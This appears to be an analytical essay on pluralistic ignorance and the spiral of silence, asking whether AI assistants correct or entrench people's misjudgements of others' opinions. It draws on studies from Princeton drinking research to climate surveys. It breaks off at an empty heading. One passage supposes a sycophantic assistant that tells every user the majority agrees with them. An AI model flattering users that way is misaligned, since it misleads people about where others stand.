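# Do AI assistants correct or entrench pluralistic ignorance about what others believe?

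## What pluralistic ignorance is, and how an assistant could affect it

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge the group's private opinions in the same direction, typically by mistaking a common view for a rare one. For example, a team of ten people might have a rule that everyone answers work messages in the evening. Seven dislike the rule, but none of them complains, because each sees colleagues answering promptly and takes their silence for approval. The rule therefore stays, even though only three people support it. Social psychologists have described states like this for about a century, among students, prison guards, churchgoers and bystanders at emergencies.

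AI assistants are a newer source of impressions about what other people think. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A member of the team might ask an assistant whether it is odd to resent evening messages. The reply may contain a majority statement, meaning any claim by an assistant about what most people, or most members of a group, think. Such a statement could show the user that the resentment is common, or it could confirm the mistaken belief that it is rare.

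A private opinion is what a person thinks, and an expressed opinion is what they say or post where others can see it. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. In the team, a typical member privately dislikes the rule, expresses no opinion about it, and believes that most of the others approve of it.

Seven of the ten people oppose the rule and three support it. The opinion distribution, meaning the shares of a defined population that give each possible answer to a question, is therefore 70 per cent against and 30 per cent for. Suppose everyone guesses how many of the ten are against the rule. The seven opponents each guess four and the three supporters each guess two, so the average guess is (7 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 3.4, or 34 per cent of the group. The perception gap is the difference between the share of people who hold a view and the share others think hold it,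 which here is 70 − 34 = 36 percentage points.

Dale Miller's review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) applies the term only to groups, because the error has to be collective. A single employee who misjudges what colleagues think is wrong but not pluralistically ignorant. The word "ignorance" is a little misleading because it suggests uncertainty, while members of such a group are confident in their mistaken beliefs about where the group stands.

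### Four things it is easily confused with

The false consensus effect is the tendency to think one's own view is more common than people who hold another view think it is. If the opponents in the team had guessed eight and the supporters five, each camp would have overestimated its own side, but the average guess would have been 7.1, which is almost exactly right. The team would then have shown false consensus without pluralistic ignorance. The earlier guesses, four and two, show both, because the opponents still guessed higher than the supporters did. Miller's review defines false consensus as a positive correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of others, and pluralistic ignorance as a difference between the average estimate and the true average. According to the review, errors of projection cancel out across a group, but this is true only when the two camps' errors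 happen to balance.

Preference falsification, a term associated with the economist Timur Kuran, means voicing a view one does not hold. If all ten members praise the rule in front of the manager after telling one another over lunch that they hate it, they are all falsifying their preferences, but nobody is wrong about what the others think. People can also misjudge one another's views when nobody has hidden anything. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which attitudes change faster than people update their beliefs about others. In the team, this would happen if everyone came to dislike the rule over one winter but still assumed that their colleagues felt as they had in the autumn.

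Plain conformity doesn't require a mistaken belief about others either. A new employee joins a different team, learns correctly that eight of her ten colleagues like the evening rule, dislikes it herself, and answers her messages anyway. She is giving way to a real majority, and an accurate count would only confirm it. Learning that two colleagues agree with her might still help her a little. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) cites Solomon Asch's 1951 work for the point that even one alternative viewpoint in a group sharply reduces the pressure to conform.

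The last case is the illusion created when everyone sees the same few well-connected people. Two of the rule's three supporters post in the team's channel all day, while the other eight members read it but seldom write. Every post is sincere, but readers see nearly unanimous enthusiasm. This illusion is one cause of pluralistic ignorance rather than an alternative to it. In a 1932 study, the psychologist Richard Schanck described a town, which he called Elm Hollow, where one outspoken church member, "Mrs. Salt", led the congregation to think it was stricter than it was. The bias can also run in a liberal direction. Students at Vassar College in the early 1970s overestimated how liberal their peers were, and the researcher attributed this to a vocal group of the most liberal students and faculty.

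Different causes call for different remedies. If the sample is unrepresentative, hearing from more people helps. But if people are misrepresenting themselves, Miller's review points out, hearing from more of them can make the error worse, as it would for a subject in "The Emperor's New Clothes" who asked the neighbours. An assistant trained on an enormous number of public statements is, in effect, in the position of a subject who has asked a great many neighbours.

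### From the fraternities to the drinking studies

Floyd Allport, a social psychologist at Syracuse University, wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". Katz and Allport introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931 in *Students' Attitudes*, which reported a large questionnaire survey of Syracuse students. The survey's best-known finding, as Miller retells it, is that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but voted to keep them out because they believed that most other members objected.

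The closing chapter of the 1931 book complicates the retelling. Katz and Allport report that no more than 5 per cent of students were willing to admit Black students to close social relationships, and that only 7 to 9 per cent would admit several other groups, including Turks, Chinese, anarchists and "loafers". They also doubt the students' explanation. A student who blames the fraternity's opinion for an exclusion may have misjudged the fraternity, or may be presenting a personal prejudice as loyalty to the group. The percentages come from students' votes on whom to exclude, so they do not show what the same students felt in private. They therefore do not flatly contradict the retelling, but they do make the founding example weaker than its reputation. The same ambiguity remains in the study of pluralistic ignorance, because someone who says "I don't mind, but the others would" may be honestly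 mistaken or making an excuse.

Experiments by Miller and Cathy McFarland show how honest mistakes of this sort arise, even among people sitting in the same room. Wardwell (1999) describes them in a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*. Participants read a nearly incomprehensible paper alone and could fetch the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. They guessed that 37 per cent of the other participants would do so, but nobody did. The researchers then had people read the paper in groups of three to eight, and told only some groups that they could ask for help. Again nobody asked. Participants who could ask rated their own understanding, relative to everyone else's, lower than participants who could not. They seem to have thought that they were silent because they were embarrassed, while the others were silent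 because they understood the paper.

This partly explains why people do not assume that everyone else shares their doubts, as they would under the false consensus effect. A person alone might well make that assumption, but seeing other people look calm overrides it.

The standard demonstration is a set of four studies of drinking at Princeton University, which Deborah Prentice and Miller published in 1993. Alcohol was central to social life there, and many students had private misgivings about it. In the first study, students from all four years rated how comfortable they and the average undergraduate were with Princeton students' drinking habits. They rated themselves as clearly less comfortable. As with the team of ten, the two figures should agree, because in a representative sample the average of the students' own ratings is the average student's comfort. Students would produce this gap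 if they misjudged their peers, but also if they understated their own comfort on the questionnaire, which is part of the wider problem of measuring perception gaps. Students also thought their peers were more uniform in their comfort than they were, which is Allport's illusion of universality again.

The gap remained in the next study, which dealt with two weaknesses in the first. Half the students answered the question about themselves first and half answered it second, in case the order had produced the gap. The researchers also asked about the student's friends, since "the average student" is a vague figure.

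In the third study, the researchers asked second-year students the same questions in September and again about eight weeks later, in December. The men's private attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, but the women's did not. Wardwell says the women instead grew more alienated from the university, whereas Schroeder and Prentice place the evidence on alienation in a separate study and report it for both sexes. Schroeder and Prentice's account is safer because one of them ran the original work.

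What happened to the men shows that a perception gap can close without anyone correcting the misperception. If enough people adopt the view they falsely ascribe to everyone else, the belief about the group becomes true, and a survey taken at that point would find no error.

The fourth study comes closest to addressing who speaks up. Princeton had just banned beer kegs, and students believed the average student was more hostile to the ban than they were. Those who felt out of step were willing to collect fewer signatures against the ban and spend fewer hours discussing how to protest, and they expected to attend fewer reunions. This is limited evidence about silence because it is a correlation and measures only what students said they would do. A student who minds the ban less also has less reason to protest it, so the finding is evidence about silence only if it holds among students with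 the same attitude to the ban, as the researchers hypothesized.

An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz measured the same misperception. According to Schroeder and Prentice, students chose one of five statements to describe their own feelings about drinking and one to describe the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, roughly that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one of those two for the campus.

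All these questions concern approval. An injunctive norm is what most people approve of, while a descriptive norm is what most people do or think. Princeton students misjudged how their peers felt about drinking. Other researchers have found errors about how much peers drink, which is a separate question. Similarly, an assistant that says "most people answer work messages in the evening" is making a different claim from one that says "most people think it right to answer them." In the ten-person team, the first claim is true and the second is false.

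### The case that assistants help, and the case that they do not

Allport thought that publishing poll results could correct pluralistic ignorance. In 1940, critics were accusing opinion polls of creating bandwagons, since people may join whichever side a poll shows to be ahead. In *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*, Allport replied that campaigners and lobbyists had always claimed public support, and that a poll could at least base the claim on fact. Allport saw more danger in people not knowing what others think, because a propagandist can then pass off almost any view as the majority's. But the remedy depended on the poll being accurate. Norm correction applies the same idea by telling people the measured share of others who hold a view or do something, in order to correct a misperception.

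The hopeful case for assistants moves that idea from the newspaper to the private conversation. It needs six premises.

1. Members of groups really do misjudge one another's private opinions.
2. The misjudgement keeps people silent who would otherwise speak.
3. When people learn the true distribution, more of them speak.
4. The assistant has an accurate picture of what the relevant people think.
5. The assistant conveys that picture in its answers.
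6. The user believes the answer and applies it to the people whose opinion matters to the user.

If all six premises hold, people who consult assistants should come to misjudge others less and speak more freely. But even if each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a 26 per cent chance that all six were.

The claims about silence and speech belong together, and the model by Gavrilets and colleagues shows how. A person in the model can speak against a rule (x = 1), speak for it (x = −1) or say nothing (x = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of

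u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx.

Here b is any material benefit from backing change, and c is what the person loses by speaking at all. The person's private attitude is y, which runs from −1 to 1, and ỹ is their belief about the group's average attitude. The weight k₁ is how much the person cares about being sincere, and k₂ is how much they care about fitting in. A person who stays silent always scores zero.

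For example, a team member might moderately dislike the evening rule (y = 0.5), with b = 0, c = 0.2 and both weights set to 1. If she believes that the group mostly favours the rule (ỹ = −0.6), speaking against it scores −0.3 and speaking for it scores −0.1, so she says nothing. If she thinks support is nearly total (ỹ = −0.9), speaking for the rule scores 0.2, so she praises a rule she dislikes. If she learns that the group leans against the rule (ỹ = 0.3), speaking against it scores 0.6, so she does so. Her private opinion is the same throughout. These numbers are only an illustration, and the model assumes that beliefs about others influence speech, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

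People in the model also observe the average of expressed positions, which leaves out everyone who said nothing. If one supporter of the evening rule speaks up and the other nine members keep quiet, support looks unanimous. The balance of opinion that a person perceives in a given setting, called the opinion climate, then discourages the next opponent from speaking too. This is the core of the spiral of silence, the theory that people who feel outnumbered speak less, which makes their view look even rarer.

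The premises about the assistant are separate but easy to conflate. A model could contain good information about opinion and still give an answer that does not reflect it. A user could receive an accurate answer and doubt it, or believe it but find it irrelevant because the figure describes a country and the user is worried about nine colleagues. Those colleagues are the reference group, the people whose opinion matters to someone deciding whether to speak. A national majority against evening messages does not establish that most of this team opposes them. Even a user who draws the right conclusion about the team does not know whether the others have drawn it, so the answer does not create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

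The rival case accepts that people misjudge one another and that the error keeps them silent. It departs from the hopeful case after that:

3. People speak more or less freely according to what they come to believe about others, whether or not the belief is true.
4. The assistant learned about opinion largely from what people say in public, so its picture repeats the public impression.
5. The assistant's answers lean towards the user, and tell users that others agree with them.
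6. Where neither of these things happens, the user doubts the answer or does not apply it to the reference group, and the error stays as it was.

The argument that assistants correct the error holds only if all its premises are true, whereas any one of three separate arguments would be enough to show that they do not correct it.

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same worry about robots that learn which norms to follow from the preferences people express. In a community with pluralistic ignorance, people express support for norms they would privately like to see dropped, so the robot ends up following those norms. The paper bases this argument on what psychologists know about people and doesn't test any machine. If the argument carries over to assistants, the results for the Princeton men suggest that some users would eventually adopt the view the assistant had wrongly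 called common.

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support, can correct some users' beliefs about their peers while misleading others. Suppose a sycophantic assistant tells every member of the team that most people there feel as they do. This is true for the seven who oppose the rule, and it corrects their mistake by accident, but it is false for the three who support it. All ten might then speak more freely. A researcher who studied only the opponents would see them learn the truth and speak up, but could not tell whether the assistant had reported opinion or flattered its users. Any fair test therefore has to include people who really are in the minority.

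Whether an assistant does harm by leaving the error uncorrected depends largely on what the user would have done otherwise. A user who asks whether the evening rule is normal and gets a bland reply has lost nothing if they would otherwise have brooded alone. But if they would have asked a colleague, who had close to a seven in ten chance of disliking the rule too, the reply replaced a conversation that might have ended the misunderstanding for both of them.

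## How large the misperceptions are, and how much is an artefact of measurement

The Princeton studies cover one campus and one subject, so they give only weak support to the premise that groups in general misjudge their members' private opinions. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) draws on a much wider base of 81 papers, mostly from economics and finance, in which researchers asked people to guess what others think, do or are like. The papers contain 434 such perceptions and just over a million observations. All the guesses come from surveys and field experiments, and none from conversations with an AI assistant.

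Because the papers used many different scales, Bursztyn and Yang count a guess as correct if it falls within half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread) of the true value. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points and 70 per cent of a group supports a policy, any guess from 60 to 80 per cent counts as correct. This standard is more lenient when values vary more. In a few studies of other people's incomes, which vary widely, nearly everyone's guesses count as correct.

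Even so, more than half of the respondents were correct on only a fifth of the perceptions, and more than three quarters answered outside the window on over 30 per cent of them.

The errors also tend to fall on one side of the truth, so they do not cancel out in the average guess. Bursztyn and Yang divide the number of people who err in the more common direction by the number who err in the other, so a ratio of 1 means that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The ratio was close to 1 in only about a tenth of cases, above 1.5 in about 80 per cent and above 2.5 in almost half. In Europe, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it, and in the United States more than eleven do.

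Much of this is still not pluralistic ignorance, which concerns the private opinions of one's own group. Many of the 434 perceptions are about incomes, immigrants or the supporters of a rival party. In eight of the papers, most of them about politics, Bursztyn and Yang could compare guesses about an in-group and an out-group on the same question. Guesses about the in-group were generally more accurate, less scattered and less one-sided. Democrats, for instance, were 42 per cent more likely than Republicans to judge correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. A person's reference group is usually an in-group, so the review's overall error rates probably overstate the errors that affect whether people stay silent. Misperceptions may also be easier to publish than accurate guesses, as Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge.

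### The climate survey

The Global Climate Change Survey avoids some of these problems, because it asked people about their own compatriots and about an opinion. Gallup interviewed 129,902 people in 125 countries for the survey in 2021 and 2022. It asked respondents whether they would be willing to contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many of 100 other respondents in their country would be. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they were willing, but the average guess was 43 per cent. The perception gap is 26 percentage points, and people on average mistook a large majority for a minority. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) weights all countries equally and reports a gap of 28.7 points.

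The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Professional involvement does not seem to help. Policymakers surveyed at a United Nations environment meeting presumably hear more about climate opinion than most people, but they estimated public support for climate action at 37 per cent when the actual figure was 69 per cent, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*.

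### The pull towards a prior guess

People can make large, one-sided errors for reasons unrelated to the subject of the question, although commentators often blame media coverage or fear. In two YouGov polls, Americans guessed on average that 30 per cent of adults are gay or lesbian, 29 per cent are bisexual and 21 per cent are transgender. The true figures are about 3, 4 and 0.6 per cent. People also underestimate large groups, such as Christians in the United States. They overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones in the same way when they judge how many of the dots on a screen are black.

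Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of the error comes from how people estimate any proportion. Someone who is unsure combines what they have seen with a prior, meaning a general expectation about what proportions tend to be. For example, a newcomer who has met three neighbours, all of whom want the street closed to cars, should not conclude that the whole street agrees. A more moderate guess will be closer to the truth on average, but relying on a prior also makes people underestimate common things and overestimate rare ones.

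Landy and colleagues also assume, from earlier work in psychology, that people handle proportions as odds on a logarithmic scale. The odds of a share p are p / (1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. Their model is then

logit(estimate) = g × logit(true share) + (1 − g) × logit(prior).

The weight g runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a person reports the true share exactly, and at 0, they report only the prior. The model assumes that the person's information is accurate, so any error it produces comes only from blending that information with the prior.

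With g = 0.5 and a prior of 50 per cent, a true share of 69 per cent produces an estimate of about 60 per cent. The true share has odds of 69 to 31, or 2.23, so its logit is 0.80. The prior's logit is zero, so the estimate's logit is half of 0.80, or 0.40. With a prior of 20 per cent, whose logit is −1.39, the estimate's logit is 0.40 − 0.69 = −0.29, which converts to about 43 per cent, the worldwide figure in the climate survey.

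| True share | Estimate with a prior of 50% | Estimate with a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 43% |
| 31% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% |

So a person with perfect information about climate opinion could give the answer that looks like pluralistic ignorance, provided the prior is low enough.

The model does well on demographic questions. Landy and colleagues fitted it to a 2014 Ipsos MORI poll in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as Muslims, the unemployed and people over 65. Respondents overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. The typical error in a country's average guess was 17 percentage points, but fell to 6 once the researchers allowed for the pull towards the prior. People in every country overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases eightfold, yet most of these guesses were lower than the model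 predicts for a group of that size. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extend the argument to a range of American minorities.

Bursztyn and Yang had already considered whether misperceptions might be measurement error. They found that people did no better in studies that paid for accuracy, and that it made little difference whether the question asked for a percentage or an absolute number. They also argue that random noise would not be so one-sided. These checks are evidence against carelessness but not against a pull towards a prior, because a careful person who is unsure will also move a guess towards the prior, which makes the errors one-sided. Another of their results is harder for Landy and colleagues to explain. If everyone's prior were 50 per cent, guesses should be most accurate when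 the truth is near the middle of the scale, but Bursztyn and Yang saw no such pattern. Their test is blunt, though, because it uses the share of correct answers, which widely scattered guesses lower even when the average is right.

The disagreement is about the prior. In the formula, the estimate always lies between the true share and the prior, so someone with a prior of 50 per cent can underestimate a majority but never mistake it for a minority. With that prior, the three YouGov guesses all imply a g of roughly a quarter. Even a pull that strong would lower 69 per cent only to 55. An estimate of 43 requires a prior below 43, and the country results require a still lower one. Willingness ranged from 30 to 93 per cent, and the average guess was too low in every country, so a single worldwide prior would have to be below 30.

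Such a low prior might have nothing to do with climate. Landy and colleagues note that the average proportion should in principle be 50 per cent, since every group has a complement, but that people may hear more about prominent minorities and come to expect small numbers. Alternatively, the prior could be a belief that few people will pay for a common good. In that case the prior is itself the misperception, and the formula only restates pluralistic ignorance mathematically.

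Reversing the question would help to show whether people expect small numbers or think poorly of their compatriots. Researchers could ask how many people would refuse to contribute, for which the true figure is 31 per cent. If people simply expect small numbers, the table gives a guess of 25 per cent, which implies that 75 per cent are willing, but if they think poorly of their compatriots, they should guess about 57 per cent. Bursztyn and Yang found few studies that ask in both directions. One that did asked about both highly and poorly educated immigrants, and respondents underestimated immigrants' education either way. An expectation of small numbers cannot explain that result, although the study concerns an out-group's schooling, not an in-group's opinions.

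Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, use the same reasoning in a reply to Guay and colleagues. In their earlier experiments, participants who saw sets of faces that were 45 per cent Black gave an average estimate clearly above 50 per cent. A prior for minorities lies below 50 per cent, so a pull towards it could not have produced that estimate. They also found that people overestimated Black faces more than White faces when either group made up a quarter of the set. Kardosh and Sklar think that minorities stand out in perception and memory, and that this works alongside the pull towards a prior. Faces are easier to count than opinions, but an outspoken member such as Mrs. Salt may stand out in memory in the same way.

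### When the gap changes direction

If people were simply pessimistic about one another's commitment to the climate, they should underestimate both what others say and what others do. Tiede, Maur and Betsch tested this prediction in five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. Their paper was first released as *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* and was published in *Nature Climate Change* in July 2026.

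In the first experiment described in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), participants said whether they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then could do so. Thirty-seven per cent said yes and 4 per cent donated. Participants guessed these figures at about 34 and 23 per cent, so they were nearly right about stated willingness but thought donors were almost six times as common as they were. In the second experiment, participants could join or give money to a constitutional complaint against the German government over its climate policy. Across the experiments, people overestimated how many others took rare and costly steps. The third experiment also covered everyday habits and eight climate policies, and participants underestimated the popularity of the popular ones and overestimated that of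 the unpopular ones.

The proportion model predicts this. With a prior of about 33 per cent and a g of about 0.2, it reproduces both guesses in the first experiment and predicts a guess of about 40 per cent for the worldwide figure of 69 per cent. The fit proves little, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two guesses, and a prior of 33 per cent is slightly too high for the least willing countries in the worldwide survey. But it shows that one habit of estimation could produce a negligible gap, a large underestimate and a large overestimate. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede said that general thought processes could account for part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance.

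But donating is an action, and people can underestimate how many others care about something while overestimating how many act on it. In the team with the evening-message rule, a member might think that only three colleagues dislike the rule when seven do, and that two would sign a complaint when nobody would. The reversal means that general pessimism about others can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle whether people misjudge private opinion.

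The last two experiments tested correction. One group learned that 4 per cent of participants had donated, another that 68 per cent were willing to contribute, and a third learned nothing. People who saw the 68 per cent figure said they were more willing to donate, but neither figure had a detectable effect on donations. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier American experiment, found that correction does raise willingness to act. A small increase in the number of donors could easily have gone unnoticed in the newer experiments. If all five were of equal size, each group would have had about 340 people, and 4 per cent of 340 is fewer than 14 donors. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist who did not take part in the research, told Milligan he was sceptical of its simplified and abstract measures,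 which may not reproduce how people decide to give.

### What people tell an interviewer

Each of these gaps compares people's guesses about others with a "true" share, which is only what people reported about themselves. If they adjust their answers to sound good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, that share is too high and part of the gap is spurious. Suppose a fifth of those who told Gallup that they would give up 1 per cent of their income did not mean it. The real share would be 55 per cent, and the gap would fall from 26 points to 12. If 38 per cent of them did not mean it, there would be no gap. Bursztyn and Yang say that people's answers about others may then be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves.

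A German comparison suggests that the benchmark can differ greatly between surveys. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, put the same 1 per cent question to a representative online sample of 1,034 people. The public's average guess was 14 points below the willingness this sample reported, but 41 points below the willingness Germans had reported to Gallup by telephone. The guesses are the same in both comparisons, so the difference of about 27 points comes entirely from the benchmark. People may be more reluctant to appear selfish to a live interviewer than in an online survey. Opinion may also have shifted, since the online survey came at least a year or two later, and the people who agree to a telephone interview may be unusual. In the United States, by contrast, an online survey and Gallup's telephone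 interviews found very similar levels of willingness.

Researchers have compared such answers with behaviour. In an American sample, people who said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The answers are therefore related to behaviour, but this does not show that 69 per cent of people are truly willing, because sincere respondents could account for the whole difference even if others overstated their willingness. Fabre, who studies attitudes to climate policy, told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that polls are rarely wrong by more than 5 per cent. That may be true of election polls, which can be checked against results, but it is hard to reconcile with two representative German samples that differ by 27 points on one question.

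At most about one in nine of the people who said yes in the first WWF experiment went on to donate. This is weaker evidence that they shaded their answers than it seems, because people fail to follow through for many reasons besides insincerity. Tiede told Milligan that more time and a choice of charity might have raised the figure.

The bias can also work in the other direction. When the common view is the embarrassing one, people will hide it from the interviewer as they hide it from their neighbours, and the survey will understate both how common the view is and how much people underestimate it. For example, an employee who resents evening messages may not admit it in a staff survey that the manager will read. Bursztyn and Yang cite studies that found such effects to be minor, including one on Saudi men's views about women working outside the home, but they also cite one on social distancing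 during the COVID-19 pandemic in which the effects mattered. Researchers therefore have to establish the size and direction of the bias for each topic.

### When "pluralistic ignorance" is the right name

The proportion problem does not affect some of the older evidence, because the researchers did not ask for proportions. Perkins and Berkowitz had students pick one statement for their own view of drinking and one for the campus's. Many more students chose a permissive statement for the campus than for themselves, which a pull towards a prior share cannot easily explain. Sevincer and colleagues used ratings for most of their questions. They found that the German public underestimated the average person's acceptance of climate taxes and climate laws by about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations respectively. These errors are modest, and much less dramatic than a gap of 41 points. Students may still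 have understated their own comfort with drinking, and Germans may have overstated their own support for climate taxes.

We can therefore reasonably accept that people often underestimate how many of their own group share a common view, and distrust the exact size of most published gaps. A fair comparison sets each gap against the error the same people make when estimating a neutral proportion of similar size. In the team of ten, seven members oppose the rule. A well-informed member with a prior of 50 per cent and g = 0.5 would guess six, but the team's average guess is 3.4. Ordinary estimation error would explain about 10 of the 36 percentage points, and something about the team would have to explain the rest.

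The term "pluralistic ignorance" applies when the error concerns the private opinions of the respondents' own group, clearly exceeds that neutral comparison, and remains when people report their own views anonymously. The case is strongest when the average guess puts a majority view below 50 per cent, because a neutral prior cannot do that. The worldwide climate result meets this condition and is probably pluralistic ignorance in part, but its benchmark is uncertain and nobody has shown where its low prior comes from. The guess that 23 per cent of people donated, when 4 per cent did, needs a different name because it is a misperception of behaviour.

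The confidence that Miller's review describes is another clue, because uncertainty is what pulls people's estimates towards a prior. Few studies measure how sure people are. In the three that Bursztyn and Yang mention, more confident respondents were more accurate, which suggests that many of the errors were uncertain guesses.

A gap between perceived and actual opinion can do harm whatever its cause. A person who guesses 43 per cent only because of a low prior may still feel outnumbered and act accordingly. But the cause does affect what a correction can achieve. Someone who was merely unsure has little reason to resist an accurate figure from a newspaper or an assistant. The correction may not last if the person inferred a group's opinion from its silence, because they will go back to the same silent group the next day.

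## Does feeling outnumbered keep people silent?

The second premise of the hopeful case for assistants is that people who wrongly feel outnumbered stay quiet because of it. The keg-ban study at Princeton gave this idea limited support, and researchers have tested it much more widely under the name "spiral of silence". Participants in that wider research answered surveys or read mock web pages, and none talked to an AI assistant.

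### How silence feeds on itself

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the West German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that most people fear isolation more than being wrong, so they watch others to learn which views are safe. She thought they use a "quasi-statistical organ" to estimate roughly how many people hold each view, and also notice how strongly people hold it and whether it seems to be gaining support. People who sense that their view is winning talk confidently, while those who sense that it is losing ground become less sure of themselves and say less.

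One view then comes up more often and the other less, which silences more of the losing side. Noelle-Neumann took an example from Alexis de Tocqueville's history of eighteenth-century France. After the French Church stopped defending itself, people who still believed feared being the only ones and went along with the general contempt for religion without sharing it.

In this theory, the direction in which opinion is moving matters even more than its current level. In January 1971, about as many West Germans supported recognising East Germany as opposed it. Each side tended to think it already had the majority, as the false consensus effect would predict. But 70 per cent of supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, while only 29 per cent of opponents expected the same of theirs. According to Noelle-Neumann, people who expect to win have little to fear from being outnumbered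 now. If she is right, an accurate report that support for a view has fallen from 65 to 55 per cent could discourage the people who hold it.

### The conversation on the train

The Allensbach interviewers measured willingness to speak by asking people whether they would join in if the other passengers on a long train journey were discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972 the subject was socialism. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany, 53 per cent of those who welcomed this wanted to discuss it, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw it as a danger.

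There were 388 people in the worried group and 229 in the other, but only about 109 of the worried would have joined the conversation, compared with about 121 of the others. A passenger listening to them would have heard a slight majority for a position that 37 per cent of the two groups held.

The difference persisted when Noelle-Neumann separated people who were interested in politics (67 against 43 per cent) from those who were not (34 against 16), which suggests that it didn't arise only because people on the left enjoyed political arguments more. Age could still explain some of it, because young people were readier to talk about any subject and may also have been more likely to welcome socialism.

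Many later studies have also asked people what they would do in an imagined setting, but respondents who only imagine a conversation on a train do not risk being snubbed. Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, discuss the suspicion that such questions make the effect look smaller than it is. *The Spiral of Silence and Fear of Isolation* (2007), a study of how Americans discussed a possible invasion of Iraq in 2002, concludes that the usual measures have probably understated conformity. But people also promise things they do not do, as the participants who offered to donate to the WWF showed, so these questions could either understate or overstate the effect.

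A survey on a single date can also miss a spiral of silence that has not begun or has already finished. According to Thurre and colleagues, an earlier review found that 28 of 32 such studies had ignored or misjudged timing.

### How strong the effect is

Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies in 1997 and found only a very small relationship between feeling supported and being willing to speak. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of r = .10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was highest, at r = .34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which people experience directly rather than only through the news, such as rising prices.

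The formula 50 ± 50r converts these correlations into numbers of people. Suppose 100 people feel supported and 100 feel outnumbered. At a correlation of .10, roughly 55 of the supported and 45 of the outnumbered speak. At .34, the numbers are 67 and 33. The conversion treats speaking and feeling outnumbered as yes-or-no matters and assumes that half of all people speak and half feel outnumbered.

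When fewer people speak, the same correlation gives a smaller difference but a larger ratio. If only a tenth of people speak, r = .10 means that about 13 in 100 people who feel supported speak, compared with 7 in 100 who feel outnumbered. Ratios can make the effect sound stronger than it is. For *Social Media and the "Spiral of Silence"* (2014), Pew Research Center asked Americans about Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance. Those who felt their co-workers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about it at work. On Facebook, people who felt their network agreed with them were about twice as likely to join in.

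An effect of this size can hide a small majority but not a large one. The table applies the two conversions to the number of people who speak in the worst case, where every member of the true majority feels outnumbered and every member of the minority feels supported.

| True share holding the view | Share of the voices if r = .10 | Share of the voices if r = .34 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 38% |
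| 60% | 55% | 42% |
| 70% | 66% | 53% |

At the average strength of this effect, any majority above 55 per cent still supplies most of the voices people hear. Among family, friends and neighbours, the effect is stronger, and a majority of up to 67 per cent could supply less than half. If silence were that strong in the team of ten, the seven opponents of evening messages would still supply slightly more than half of the voices, yet the team's average guess was that 34 per cent were opposed. Silence would then explain less than half of the team's error, and the rest would need another cause, such as colleagues taking silence for approval.

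The table covers only one round, and according to the theory, the effect compounds. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* uses a computer simulation in which people learn from others' reactions whether speaking brings them support or trouble. If members of a minority interact slightly more with one another, they keep receiving support and keep talking. Members of the majority meet more challenge than agreement, and they go quiet. The simulation shows that a minority can silence a majority this way, but not how often it happens.

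The figure of .34 is probably somewhat inflated by chance, because it is the highest of several subgroup results. It also concerns the people someone is talking to, who may not be the people whose opinion they have in mind. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (2014) describes studies in which the views of people close by mattered more. In one, what people thought their family and friends believed predicted their willingness to speak, but what they thought society at large believed did not. The 2018 meta-analysis found no such difference across its 66 studies, which is better evidence than any single study.

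### Twelve communities on Reddit

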